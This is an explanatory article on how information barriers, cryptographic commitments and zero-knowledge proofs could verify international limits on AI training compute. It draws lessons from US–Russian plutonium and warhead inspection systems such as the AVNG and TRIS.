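# Information barriers and zero-knowledge proofs for verifying limits on AI without revealing capabilities

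## Proving compliance while keeping the model secret

Information barriers and zero-knowledge proofs are two ways to check a claim about something without seeing the thing itself. Arms-control engineers built information barriers for inspecting nuclear warheads. Cryptographers developed zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s as purely theoretical work on how much a proof reveals. Since 2023, a small group of researchers has tried to apply both ideas to artificial intelligence, where rival states might agree to limit the most capable systems and would then need to verify each other's compliance.

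Limits on AI are hard to agree on without checks. A state that slows its own AI work while a rival continues in secret may end up weaker and hardly any safer, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). But the access needed for checking is also useful for spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a study of new technology in arms control, points out that a state has to reveal where its military bases are to show that none of them holds a banned weapon, which gives its rival a list of targets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats this problem as the main reason arms control is rare, because monitoring has to make a state's arming visible enough to reassure the other side but no more visible than the state's own security allows. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific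 Advisory Board on the most advanced general-purpose models, applies the same "transparency-security tradeoff" to AI.

AI may be a harder case than nuclear weapons. Some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and an article in War on the Rocks warns that a race one side might win permanently may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

### What the prover wants to hide

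Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party under inspection, which owns the data centre (or the warhead) and wants to keep its secrets. The verifier checks whether the prover keeps to the agreement. Under a treaty, the prover would be a government, which could bind the companies on its territory, and the verifier would be another government or an international body.

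An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step during training. The weights are only one of the things a state would want to keep secret from a rival.

| Secret | What it is | What a rival gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | A working copy of the model without the cost of training it, and a chance to search it for weak points |
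| Architecture | The plan of the network: its size and how its parts connect | A shortcut past the designs that failed |
| Training methods | The algorithms and settings that turn data into weights | More capability from the chips it already has |
| Data | Text, code, images and users' requests | Material to train on, private information about people, and hints about the model's purpose |
| Total compute | The number of operations spent on training, and the chips available | An estimate of how far ahead the prover is and how fast it could go |
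| Military uses | Which forces and agencies rely on the model, and for what | Knowledge of what to defend against and what to attack |

These items differ in how much harm a leak would do. Baker and colleagues regard weights and algorithms as an AI laboratory's core property, because anyone who obtains them benefits directly. They worry less about a register of who owns which data centres. A rival could use it to pick targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same danger. Total compute is awkward because several drafts of an AI agreement would limit it. Disclosing only whether a run stayed under the limit reveals less than disclosing the figure, but it still reveals some information.

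### Barriers and proofs

An information barrier is a device or procedure that takes a sensitive measurement and gives the verifier only an agreed answer, usually yes or no. Both sides have to trust it, so the verifier must check that the equipment reports accurately (authentication) and the prover must check that it does not leak secrets (certification). In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser write that if the prover supplies the equipment, certification is fairly easy but authentication is extremely difficult. They suspect that it may not be possible to achieve both at once.

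A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The definition goes back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), which observed that ordinary proofs usually reveal more than they need to. For example, the obvious way to prove that some round trip on a map passes through every town exactly once is to draw the route, but then the verifier also learns the route. An earlier conference version of the paper had already loosened the idea of a proof by letting the verifier ask questions instead of reading a finished text, and by accepting a very small chance that the verifier is wrong.

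In a common illustration of a zero-knowledge proof, Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are identical except for colour. Ben cannot tell red from green and suspects that the balls are identical. Ann wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. Ben holds one ball in each hand behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. Ann says whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times.

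If the balls differ, Ann answers correctly every time and convinces Ben. Cryptographers call this completeness, meaning that an honest prover with a true claim succeeds. If the balls are the same, Ann can only guess, so her chance of passing is 1/2 for one round and (1/2)^n for n rounds, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds. This property is called soundness, and it means that a false claim fails except with a small probability. The verifier can make that probability as small as it likes by asking for more rounds.

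The third property is zero knowledge. Ben knew before each answer whether he had swapped the balls, so once he accepts that they differ, he could have written Ann's answers himself. Her answers don't help him tell red from green. Similarly, the formal definition requires that anything the verifier can do after the exchange, it could have done before by simply believing the claim.

Philippe and colleagues stress that each guarantee protects only a party that follows the rules. The proof is no longer sound if Ben swaps in a pattern that Ann can predict, and it no longer protects the secret if Ann lets slip that "the red one is on the left".

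Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP roughly covers statements whose ordinary proofs a computer can check quickly. "These weights came out of this training procedure" is one such statement, since a computer can check it by going through the training steps. The theorem does not establish that these proofs are practical, and for large models the main obstacle is the amount of computation they need.

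### Fixing data without showing them

A proof about a training run must be tied to specific data and weights. Otherwise, the prover could train one model and prove things about another. Cryptographic commitments, which rely on hash functions, prevent this.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The function SHA-256, for example, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unpredictable file from its hash. A prover can therefore hash the log of a training run in January and give the verifier only the 64 characters, which serve as a cryptographic commitment to the log. If the verifier asks for the log in June and the prover has changed even one digit, its hash will not match the one from January.

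A hash alone does not hide data that are easy to guess. If the prover commits to the number of chips it owns by hashing that number, the verifier can hash every number from one to ten million and look for the match. To prevent this, the prover adds a long random string to the number before hashing, and reveals the string only when it opens the commitment.

Large training runs leave millions of records, and a single hash over all of them would force the prover to open everything in order to show one page. A Merkle tree, which takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. Take four records, A, B, C and D:

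1. The prover hashes each record, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes a and b together to get p, and c and d together to get q.
3. It hashes p and q together to get r, the root, and gives the verifier r alone.

Later the verifier asks for record C. The prover sends C along with two hashes, d and p. The verifier hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get q, combines p with q, and checks that the result is r. It has now seen C but only hashes of the rest. The saving grows with the size of the tree. For about a million records, the prover sends the one record and twenty hashes, which total 640 bytes with SHA-256.

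*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitoring scheme based on commitments. Network taps on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world would compute hashes, or fingerprints, of the passing traffic. The verifier would receive the hashes while the prover kept the data. When the verifier picked a hash, the prover would have to send the matching data to a sealed facility, which would run the checks without showing the verifier the contents. The verifier would not need to pick many. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random picks have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of including at least one false record, however many records there are in total.

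A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove facts about how it trained a model without revealing the training data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such scheme, ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later ask for the result of some calculation on the committed data. *ZKBoost* (2026), which deals with a family of models much simpler than language models, defines the three properties of a zero-knowledge proof for this setting. An honest prover can always produce a valid proof, anyone who produces one must know a dataset that yields the model, and the proof leaks nothing about the dataset or the model beyond the commitments. The proof does not hide anything that the statement being proved makes public. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for language models, the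 weights stay hidden but the declared architecture is public.

### The example agreement: notice above 10^26 operations

A good test case for all these techniques is a simple agreement in which two states each promise to notify the other before carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The UN board's brief describes a similar arrangement, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firms that supply the computing power would check the notice before granting access.

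The example's threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't mark a natural boundary. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification and found that four name a threshold. Those four would forbid training runs starting at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, and one of them would start monitoring at 10^22.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The UN board gives several reasons for basing verification on it. Frontier models need enormous amounts of it, and the amount has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The chips are physical objects in large buildings, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

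There are two ways to count the operations used in training. The first is to calculate them from the number of weights in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it reads. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token: two to run the model forwards and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26, operations.

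The other count uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak operations per second, the running time in seconds, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. An H100, the Nvidia chip used as the usual unit in this literature, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If training achieves 40 per cent of that, a cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and a cluster of 10,000 needs more than nine months.

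A verifier would want to know both how much work the declared run accounts for and how much the chips did in total. If the run accounts for two weeks of work and the chips were busy for four, the prover would have to explain the other two. The treaty would also have to specify which computation counts toward the limit, for example whether to include abandoned runs, or the work of an older model that writes training text for a new one. Even a perfect count would only be a proxy, and Baker and colleagues caution that a limit in FLOP may not fully capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities.

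### Chips under monitoring, and hidden ones

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four parts. Under the example agreement, the verifier must establish that the prover ran the training it declared, that this training meets the rule, that the declared data centres ran no other large job, and that the prover has no undeclared data centres. Information barriers, signed records, re-running and zero-knowledge proofs can help with the first three. They give evidence only about monitored chips and sites, so they cannot show that no hidden site exists. Cankaya and colleagues put undeclared hardware outside the scope of their design.

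A hidden site could be large enough to break a limit of 10^26 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most facilities of 10,000 H100s or more, which draw at least about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. This estimate comes from a single open study and assumes that nobody is trying to hide. They conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. By the arithmetic above, a site with 100,000 H100s would cross the example threshold in a month.

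In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) regards a cluster of about eight H100s as effectively undetectable. Such a cluster would need nearly a thousand years to reach 10^26 operations, so it doesn't threaten the example agreement. It matters for a ban on research, however, because about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than a cluster of this size provides. Scher also lists secret state data centres among the threats, and the proposed countermeasures are mostly old ones: whistleblowers, interviews, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

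## The information barrier for plutonium inspections, 1996–2002

Verifying the example agreement on training runs requires determining whether a secret quantity is above or below a public number. In the 1990s the United States and Russia faced the same kind of problem with plutonium. Both had more than their shrinking arsenals needed and had announced that they would release some from military use. In September 1996 they and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could confirm that the released plutonium never went back into weapons.

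Some of the surplus was still in warhead parts with secret designs, such as pits (the plutonium cores of warheads). The two states could have melted these parts down before letting inspectors in, but Shea (2001) warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that this could delay inspections by decades. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, estimated that processing the 34 tonnes each side had promised to dispose of under a separate agreement would take about 20 years. The Initiative therefore set out to inspect the parts as they were.

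Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes four levels of ambition that the parties considered. At Level 1, the IAEA would accept only material that no longer contained secret information. At Level 2, it would accept material in secret forms without trying to establish that the material came from warheads. At Level 3, it would confirm that an object was a warhead or a particular warhead part, and at Level 4, it would track weapons from the moment they left their missiles. The parties chose Level 2.

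### Why ordinary instruments reveal too much

In states without nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors compare what a government declares with their own measurements. They may measure every nuclear property of the material and take samples to a laboratory. Neither the declaration nor these unrestricted measurements are possible for a pit. According to Shea, the United States and Russia could not even declare a pit's properties without breaking their own secrecy laws and Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-armed members to help other states make weapons.

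The measurements were just as much of a problem. The parties first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets and found none. They then reviewed every method they could identify, starting with the IAEA's, and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets to anyone who saw the raw data. The instruments record which isotopes (kinds of plutonium atom) an object contains and how much plutonium it holds, and both are design information.

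Calibration was also difficult. Inspectors normally calibrate an instrument on independently verified samples that resemble the objects they will measure. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) point out in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* that nobody can do this with secret objects, because verifying the sample would reveal the secret. The method therefore had to work after calibration on unclassified plutonium that might be quite unlike a pit.

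The parties settled on verifying attributes, which are agreed properties that an object either has or lacks. The Trilateral Initiative used three: the container holds plutonium, the plutonium is weapons-grade, and its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. The instruments would take full measurements behind an information barrier, and the inspector would see only a yes or no for each attribute.

### From the detector to the green light

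The AVNG, the system that Langner and colleagues specified, combines two standard safeguards instruments. One is a gamma-ray spectrometer with a very pure germanium crystal. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at particular energies, measured in thousands of electronvolts (keV). Plutonium-240 has a line at 642.4 keV, between plutonium-239 lines at 640.0 and 645.9 keV. The spectrometer records these lines, and software separates the peaks and calculates the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The parties defined weapons-grade plutonium as having a ratio of 0.1 or less.

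Gamma-ray lines so close together in energy pass through shielding about equally well, so a steel container hardly changes their ratio. Higher-energy gamma rays also penetrate shielding better. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, calculate that 0.3 millimetres of lead stops half the gamma rays at 150 keV, while stopping half at 600 keV takes 5.2 millimetres.

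Gamma rays give a poor estimate of mass because plutonium absorbs most of the rays from its own interior. Neutrons escape more easily. Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously, and each split releases a few neutrons at almost the same moment. A neutron multiplicity counter surrounds the container with detector tubes and records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. The software uses these rates to estimate the mass of plutonium-240, then divides it by the isotope's share of the plutonium, taken from the gamma measurement, to get the total plutonium mass. For example, if the container holds 130 grams of plutonium-240 and the isotope's share is 6.5 per cent, the total is about 2 kilograms.

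All of these intermediate figures are secret, so the system is designed to store as few of them as possible for as short a time as possible. The two instruments measure simultaneously to shorten the time the computer must keep one result while waiting for the other. The computers have no hard drives. Their programs are on read-only memory chips, and the secret data are in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Shielded cabinets stop electromagnetic signals from leaking out and prevent anyone outside from sending in signals to influence the result. The operator has a few switches and no keyboard.

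A final program compares each result with its threshold. The outcome leaves the cabinet through a data barrier, a one-way connection that carries only the few permitted bits. The inspector sees a green or a red light for each attribute. If anyone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data.

The system also has an open mode, in which inspectors can watch the raw data while it measures a harmless source. This is possible because only measurements of the inspected plutonium are secret. MacArthur argues in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that the machine must be unclassified, since otherwise the two sides could not share its full design.

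Inspectors would have had to measure only a sample of the containers. The working group took a loss of about 1 per cent of the monitored stock as the point at which cheating might matter strategically, and based its sampling on that figure. By the same arithmetic as for the hashed traffic records, about 300 random checks would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of that size.

### The demonstration at Los Alamos

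American laboratories began building prototypes in 1997. *Attribute Measurement Systems Prototypes and Equipment in the United States* (Langner, Landry and colleagues, 2001) dates the first demonstration to December of that year, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. The most ambitious demonstration took place at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000, when a delegation of Russian officials watched a system measure a real pit (the official account is *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*). This event was formally separate from the Trilateral Initiative, though many of the same experts took part. Its system tested six attributes instead of the Initiative's three.

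| Attribute | Dividing line at Los Alamos | In the Trilateral set? |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Several characteristic gamma peaks, at five sigma (five times the typical random fluctuation) | Yes |
| Isotopic ratio | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.1 | Yes |
| Mass | 500 grams | Yes, with a threshold for each site |
| Age | 1 January 1997, between "old" and "new" plutonium | No |
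| Absence of oxide | Oxide counts as present only if alpha is above 0.5 and a gamma peak appears at 871 keV (at three sigma) | No |
| Symmetry | A 15 per cent deviation, in any of eight banks of neutron detectors, from the average of all eight | No |

The oxide test distinguishes the plutonium metal in pits from the oxide powder common in civilian industry. The neutron counter measures alpha, the ratio of neutrons from reactions with light elements such as oxygen to neutrons from spontaneous fission, which is close to zero for pure metal. The 871-keV peak comes from excited oxygen nuclei. The system reports oxide only if alpha is high and the peak is present, which makes it easy for an object to pass as metal. Oxide with a high alpha would still count as metal if shielding hid the peak.

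If the eight banks average 1,000 counts in the symmetry test, the object fails when any bank records fewer than 850 or more than 1,150. A pit in the middle of the counter should pass, and so should a plain ball.

The order of the measurements was meant to persuade the visitors that the lights reflected real measurements. The operators calibrated the system and then, in open mode, measured two sources with known properties: an uneven arrangement of metal plates with too much plutonium-240, and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. Then they switched to secure mode and measured the pit. The Russians then picked one of the two known sources, the oxide, and the operators measured it again in secure mode to check that the results matched the earlier ones. Finally, the operators tried to breach the barrier to show that the watchdog would shut the system down.

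The Russians learned that an information barrier could work on a real weapon part, and that the pit had the weapons-grade characteristics its owners had declared. They learned very little else about the pit. The United States had already disclosed that every American pit containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it, and the 500-gram threshold was based on that fact.

The prototypes were also hard to debug because some faults appeared only in secure mode, when the barrier hid diagnostic information from everyone, including the engineers. Langner and colleagues describe spending a great deal of time hunting for these faults. They suggested a private display that would show error codes to the host, with a data barrier to reassure inspectors that the host wasn't using the display to tamper with the machine.

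### One machine, two suspicious owners

The host must certify that the machine will not leak secrets before putting a pit inside it, and the inspectors must authenticate the same machine before they can trust its green light. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, writes that the host's first aim is to protect its secrets and its second is to honour its declaration.

The host's and the inspectors' examinations of the equipment each make the other harder. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers the case where the IAEA supplies the equipment. The host would examine it using undisclosed methods. If the host accepted the machine, the IAEA would have to confirm that nobody had altered it in the meantime. If the host rejected the machine, it might neither explain why nor return it.

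*Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, reports that a review of IAEA-built equipment could have taken 18 months. The working group preferred that the states build several copies. The IAEA would take one away to examine and keep the others under seal until it needed them. A host that tampered with only some of the copies would risk being caught, since it couldn't know which one the IAEA would choose, but the examiners could still miss a hidden flaw present in all of them.

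The most dangerous flaw would be a program that works correctly during tests but shows green whenever a secret object is inside. The AVNG's designers used two computers to guard against this. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues (2010) explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that only the control computer receives the signal that an item is secret, and it cannot pass anything to the measurement computer. The measurement computer therefore runs the same operations whether or not the item is secret. Even so, a rigged program could in principle recognise a test source from its gamma spectrum alone. Langner and colleagues proposed an electronic simulator that would let inspectors feed the system artificial detector signals, so that they would not have to depend on test materials controlled by the host. Thron and colleagues concede that authentication generally provides many layers of partial evidence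 rather than absolute confidence.

### How the Initiative ended

By November 2001 the two governments were close to settling a model agreement with the IAEA. In Shea's account, the new administrations then halted the work. George W. Bush's government did not support a disarmament agenda agreed at an international conference in 2000, which included the Initiative, and Vladimir Putin's was less interested than its predecessor. Cliff and colleagues add that Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not get it. The separate plutonium disposal agreement of 2000 had also drawn political attention away. In September 2002 the parties declared the Initiative complete and stopped.

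Other disputes were partly technical. The United States wanted to submit whole pits, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first, so the two sides could not proceed in step. They had not agreed on when inspections of a batch could end, who would pay, or what should happen after a red light, which might mean fraud or a faulty detector. Mayhew thinks that with more time the parties could probably have settled authentication, cost and the conditions for ending inspections.

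The working group's final report found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections. But this judgement came from the people who had developed the method, and it concerned whether the method could work, not whether a machine was ready. Shea's report from late 2001 describes authentication as the IAEA's most challenging task, and at that time the parties were still arranging contracts for the first system meant for a real site. The group had done no comparable work on uranium. Political decisions ended the Initiative before anyone had a device that an inspector could use.

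### The AVNG at Sarov

The laboratories continued the work without the IAEA. The United States paid for the AVNG, and a Russian weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov built it. In June 2009 the Russians demonstrated it to American observers over three days. Its thresholds were an isotopic ratio below 0.1 and a mass above 2 kilograms.

The observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area and followed the work by telephone and a video they watched each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over objects the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the recording. Once they telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave. They also asked for a calibration run with an empty container, which the system correctly rejected.

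Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010) report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the system showed the correct lights for every measurement. A 3.5-kilogram source of weapons-grade plutonium passed all three tests. For the secure measurement, the operators used a source with an isotopic ratio of 0.25 and filled in the grooves on its container that marked it as harmless. When they opened a door during this measurement, the system shut itself down.

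This is good evidence that the machine worked as its designers intended, but the test was not demanding. The only source measured in secure mode was a kilogram of plutonium that should have failed on both ratio and mass, so the observers never saw a secure-mode pass. The test included no weapon parts. A fourth source, at 2 kilograms and a ratio of 0.10, was almost exactly at both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues do not list it among their measurements.

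The AVNG never went into service. Luke regards it as proof that adversaries can design such a machine together, but thinks the project took much too long and lost staff. In *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament*, Rockwood and Shea (2015) call the wider framework ready for any nuclear-armed state to take up and finish. Mayhew notes that finishing the AVNG would include authentication by the IAEA.

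### What a green light is worth

The attribute approach works fairly well for Level 2, because even a state that tries to cheat must put more than 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium into a container to get it past the AVNG, and that plutonium then stays under inspection. If the aim is to take plutonium out of military use, it hardly matters whether the plutonium was ever inside a warhead.

A state could cheat an agreement that counted pits by submitting smaller pieces of plutonium. Suppose the agreement required each side to submit 1,000 pits and, for illustration, that each pit held 4 kilograms. A state could cast 1,000 balls of slightly more than 2 kilograms each, pass every test and keep nearly 2 tonnes of plutonium. With the Los Alamos threshold of 500 grams, it could keep nearly 3.5 tonnes.

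The three extra attributes don't solve this, because a 600-gram ball of old weapons-grade metal would pass all six tests at Los Alamos even though it is not a warhead part. Göttsche and Kirchner list later American work that added the mass of high explosive and several properties of uranium, which would make a fake harder to build. Each added attribute excludes some fakes, but the list can include only properties the host is willing to have confirmed.

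Göttsche and Kirchner warn that a threshold far from the true value makes the test lose its relevance, while a threshold close to it reveals the value. They suggest that a low threshold such as 500 grams may also leave a margin for shielding that the host has not declared, which would make the measured mass too small. A limit on training compute avoids this tradeoff because the rule itself sets the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 operations works equally well whether the secret total is just below it or a thousand times smaller.

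A 2.4-millimetre layer of plutonium stops half the gamma rays at 600 keV, so the measured isotopic ratio is that of an object's outer layer and may be wrong for the rest. Any error carries over to the mass, which is calculated from the same ratio. If the surface were 6.6 per cent plutonium-240 and the whole object averaged 17.2 per cent, the calculated mass would be about 2.6 times the true value.

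To establish that an object is a warhead of a particular type (Level 3), inspectors would need to compare it with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead they already accept as real. Shea recalls that this would have raised far greater security concerns, along with the problem of authenticating the template.

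## Template systems and the search for electronics both sides trust

A machine behind an information barrier makes a template by recording the gamma rays from a warhead, or a warhead part, that both sides accept as real. It later measures other objects that the prover declares to be of the same type, and displays only "match" or "no match". Nobody has to declare a threshold. The 600-gram ball of plutonium that would pass every attribute test at Los Alamos should fail this one, because it would not give off the same gamma rays as a pit.

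Matching is also quicker than measuring attributes. The machine doesn't have to separate neighbouring gamma lines or calculate a mass, so a simple low-resolution detector is enough. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, estimate that measuring takes a few minutes instead of several hours.

The drawback is that the template is secret, and the system has to store it between inspections. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, write that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes and well suited to agreements that cover many items of the same type. But Yan and Glaser note that most research in the 1990s moved from templates to attributes, partly because nobody had settled how to handle the secret template.

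### From CIVET to TRIS

The earliest design came from Brookhaven National Laboratory. *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (Sastre, 1988) proposed an arms-control system that would use secret information while keeping it confidential. Yan and Glaser list CIVET as the first template system, but Kütt and Glaser count it as an attribute system. Its high-resolution gamma detector could serve either kind of system.

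Much of the testing took place at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons. Since 1994, Pantex has used a portable system from Sandia National Laboratories to check that sealed containers hold the pits their labels describe. These checks were domestic and involved no foreign inspectors. In 1997 Sandia demonstrated a version for arms control, the Radiation Inspection System (RIS), which showed only unclassified results. It had no protection against tampering, and it ran on a laptop, which is hard to inspect, as Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) concede in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*.

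*Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014), a set of Sandia slides for a US–China workshop, summarises a Pantex demonstration of RIS, CIVET and a third system that also used neutrons. All three could clearly tell different types of weapon and component apart, but identifying an individual weapon was very difficult. A match therefore shows that a container holds a certain type of warhead. Inspectors need seals and tags to know that it is the same warhead they saw last month. The slides give no error rates, and Tewell says that finding the tightest achievable tolerance would take a large population of like and unlike items.

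Uranium is harder to match because other materials in a weapon easily absorb the weak gamma rays of uranium-235. Oak Ridge National Laboratory addressed this with a system that can send neutrons or gamma rays into a weapon and record the response. In a blind experiment, the system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapon and component. According to Yan and Glaser, however, nobody seems to have combined it with an information barrier.

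In 1999 Sandia built a better barrier into the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS), a portable attribute system with a single germanium detector. It was meant for START III, a planned US–Russian treaty (Seager, 2007, *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*). TRADS estimated plutonium mass from gamma rays alone, so the agreed threshold might have had to be considerably lower than the true mass. Between 1999 and 2001, Sandia reused its "trusted processor", a sealed computer, in a template system, TRIS. Tests at Pantex showed that TRIS could reliably identify various types of weapons, pits and the sealed assemblies that hold a weapon's second stage.

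By then the treaty had stalled, and START III negotiations never began. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) recounts that the United States presented a draft protocol on warhead monitoring in early 2000 and found the Russians uninterested.

### How TRIS decides on a match

The trusted processor consists of two identical small computers in a welded steel can. The "red" computer handles the secret measurements, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. A steel plate separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes in it. Once secret data are present, the red computer can send only whole numbers, each standing for a fixed message that the black computer displays.

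The detector first records the background radiation with a tungsten shield in front of it. The red computer sets its energy scale from the known gamma lines of thorium in a few welding rods. It then measures the item, sorts the gamma rays into 17 broad energy groups and subtracts the background. For a reference item, these 17 numbers and their uncertainties are the template.

Warheads of the same type are never exactly alike, so the comparison has to allow for normal differences. In Seager's list of Sandia's groups, the one around 186 keV, which shows uranium-235, has a tolerance of 1 per cent. The group around 662 keV, which contains a line of americium-241, has a tolerance of 20 per cent because the amount of americium varies between batches of plutonium. The program ignores the group between 198 and 230 keV because of a uranium isotope whose amount also varies.

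For each group, the program takes the difference between the item's count and the template's, divides it by the expected spread and squares the result. It then roughly averages these squares to get the reduced chi-square. TRIS reports a match if this figure is below 4. Suppose the template has 10,000 counts in a group and the expected spread is 200. A new item with 10,300 counts contributes (300/200)², or 2.25, and one with 10,500 contributes 6.25. An item that contributed 6.25 in every group would fail.

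### Keeping the template in joint custody

A host that could replace the template with one taken from a dummy could pass dummies for years. An inspector who could read the template would learn about the weapon's design. TRIS deals with the first danger through a digital signature that neither side can produce alone:

1. The host and the inspector each generate a random number and bring it on a small memory chip.
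2. The red computer combines the two numbers into a private key and calculates a matching public key, which both sides may know. It writes the public key to a chip that accepts data only once.
3. It measures the reference item, signs the template with the private key and stores the signed template on another write-once chip.
4. When the operators switch the power off, the private key disappears from memory.

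At each later inspection, the machine uses the public key to check the signature before it compares anything. A host that knows only its own random number can't work out the private key, so it can't sign a substitute. This assumes that the red computer, which the host supplied, doesn't retain the private key or the inspector's number.

The signature does not hide the template, so the chip is still secret and must stay under guard. *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* (Hamel, 2019) sketches a procedure in which the host does all the handling while the inspector watches. The host seals the chip in a tamper-evident container, and the inspector checks the seal before the next measurement.

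### Is the first warhead real?

A template system works only if the reference item is genuine. If the host presents a dummy at the start, every identical dummy will match it, and the signature will protect a worthless template.

The usual answer is to select the reference warhead, which Yan and Glaser call the "golden warhead", at random. The inspectors choose a missile from those the host has declared as deployed, watch the host remove a warhead and follow it to the machine. A state that relies on its missiles for deterrence has a strong reason to keep real warheads on them, and it can't know in advance which missile the inspectors will choose.

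Suppose a state has put identical dummies on one missile in ten. A single draw has a 10 per cent chance of producing a false reference. If the inspectors draw five warheads and require all five to match, the chance that all are dummies is one in 100,000. There is about a 41 per cent chance that the five include both dummies and real warheads, and the mismatch would then expose the state. The argument is weaker for retired types that exist only in storage, since the state no longer depends on them working.

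Tewell also suggests measuring attributes of the reference item, for example to confirm that it contains weapons-grade plutonium. That would exclude crude dummies but would have the same weaknesses as other attribute tests.

Two questions on Tewell's list remain open. One is whether the host must also present an object that should fail, since a machine that always shows "match" would pass every other test. The other is what to do when an item fails but the host insists it is genuine. The barrier hides the data that would explain the failure. Kütt and Glaser add that the two sides would have to negotiate the tolerance, allowing for manufacturing differences and the age of the weapons.

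### What a chip might be hiding

Under earlier treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one type of detector has ever been used in a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. It was a simple neutron counter, which inspectors used under the New START treaty to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. No treaty has yet allowed inspectors to confirm by measurement that an object is a warhead.

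For that task Seager and colleagues assume that the host must supply the equipment, because protecting the host's secrets comes first. But as Glaser explains in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine show green whenever the host wants. And the inspector can't take the machine home afterwards, because it has held secret data.

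TRIS lets an inspector check its software. The inspector types in a number, and the machine hashes its entire software together with that number. The result must match the one from an identical processor whose software the inspector knows to be correct. Since the inspector picks the number on the spot, the machine can't have the right answer stored in advance. A chip with a hidden second circuit could still defeat the check by keeping a clean copy of the software to hash while it runs something else.

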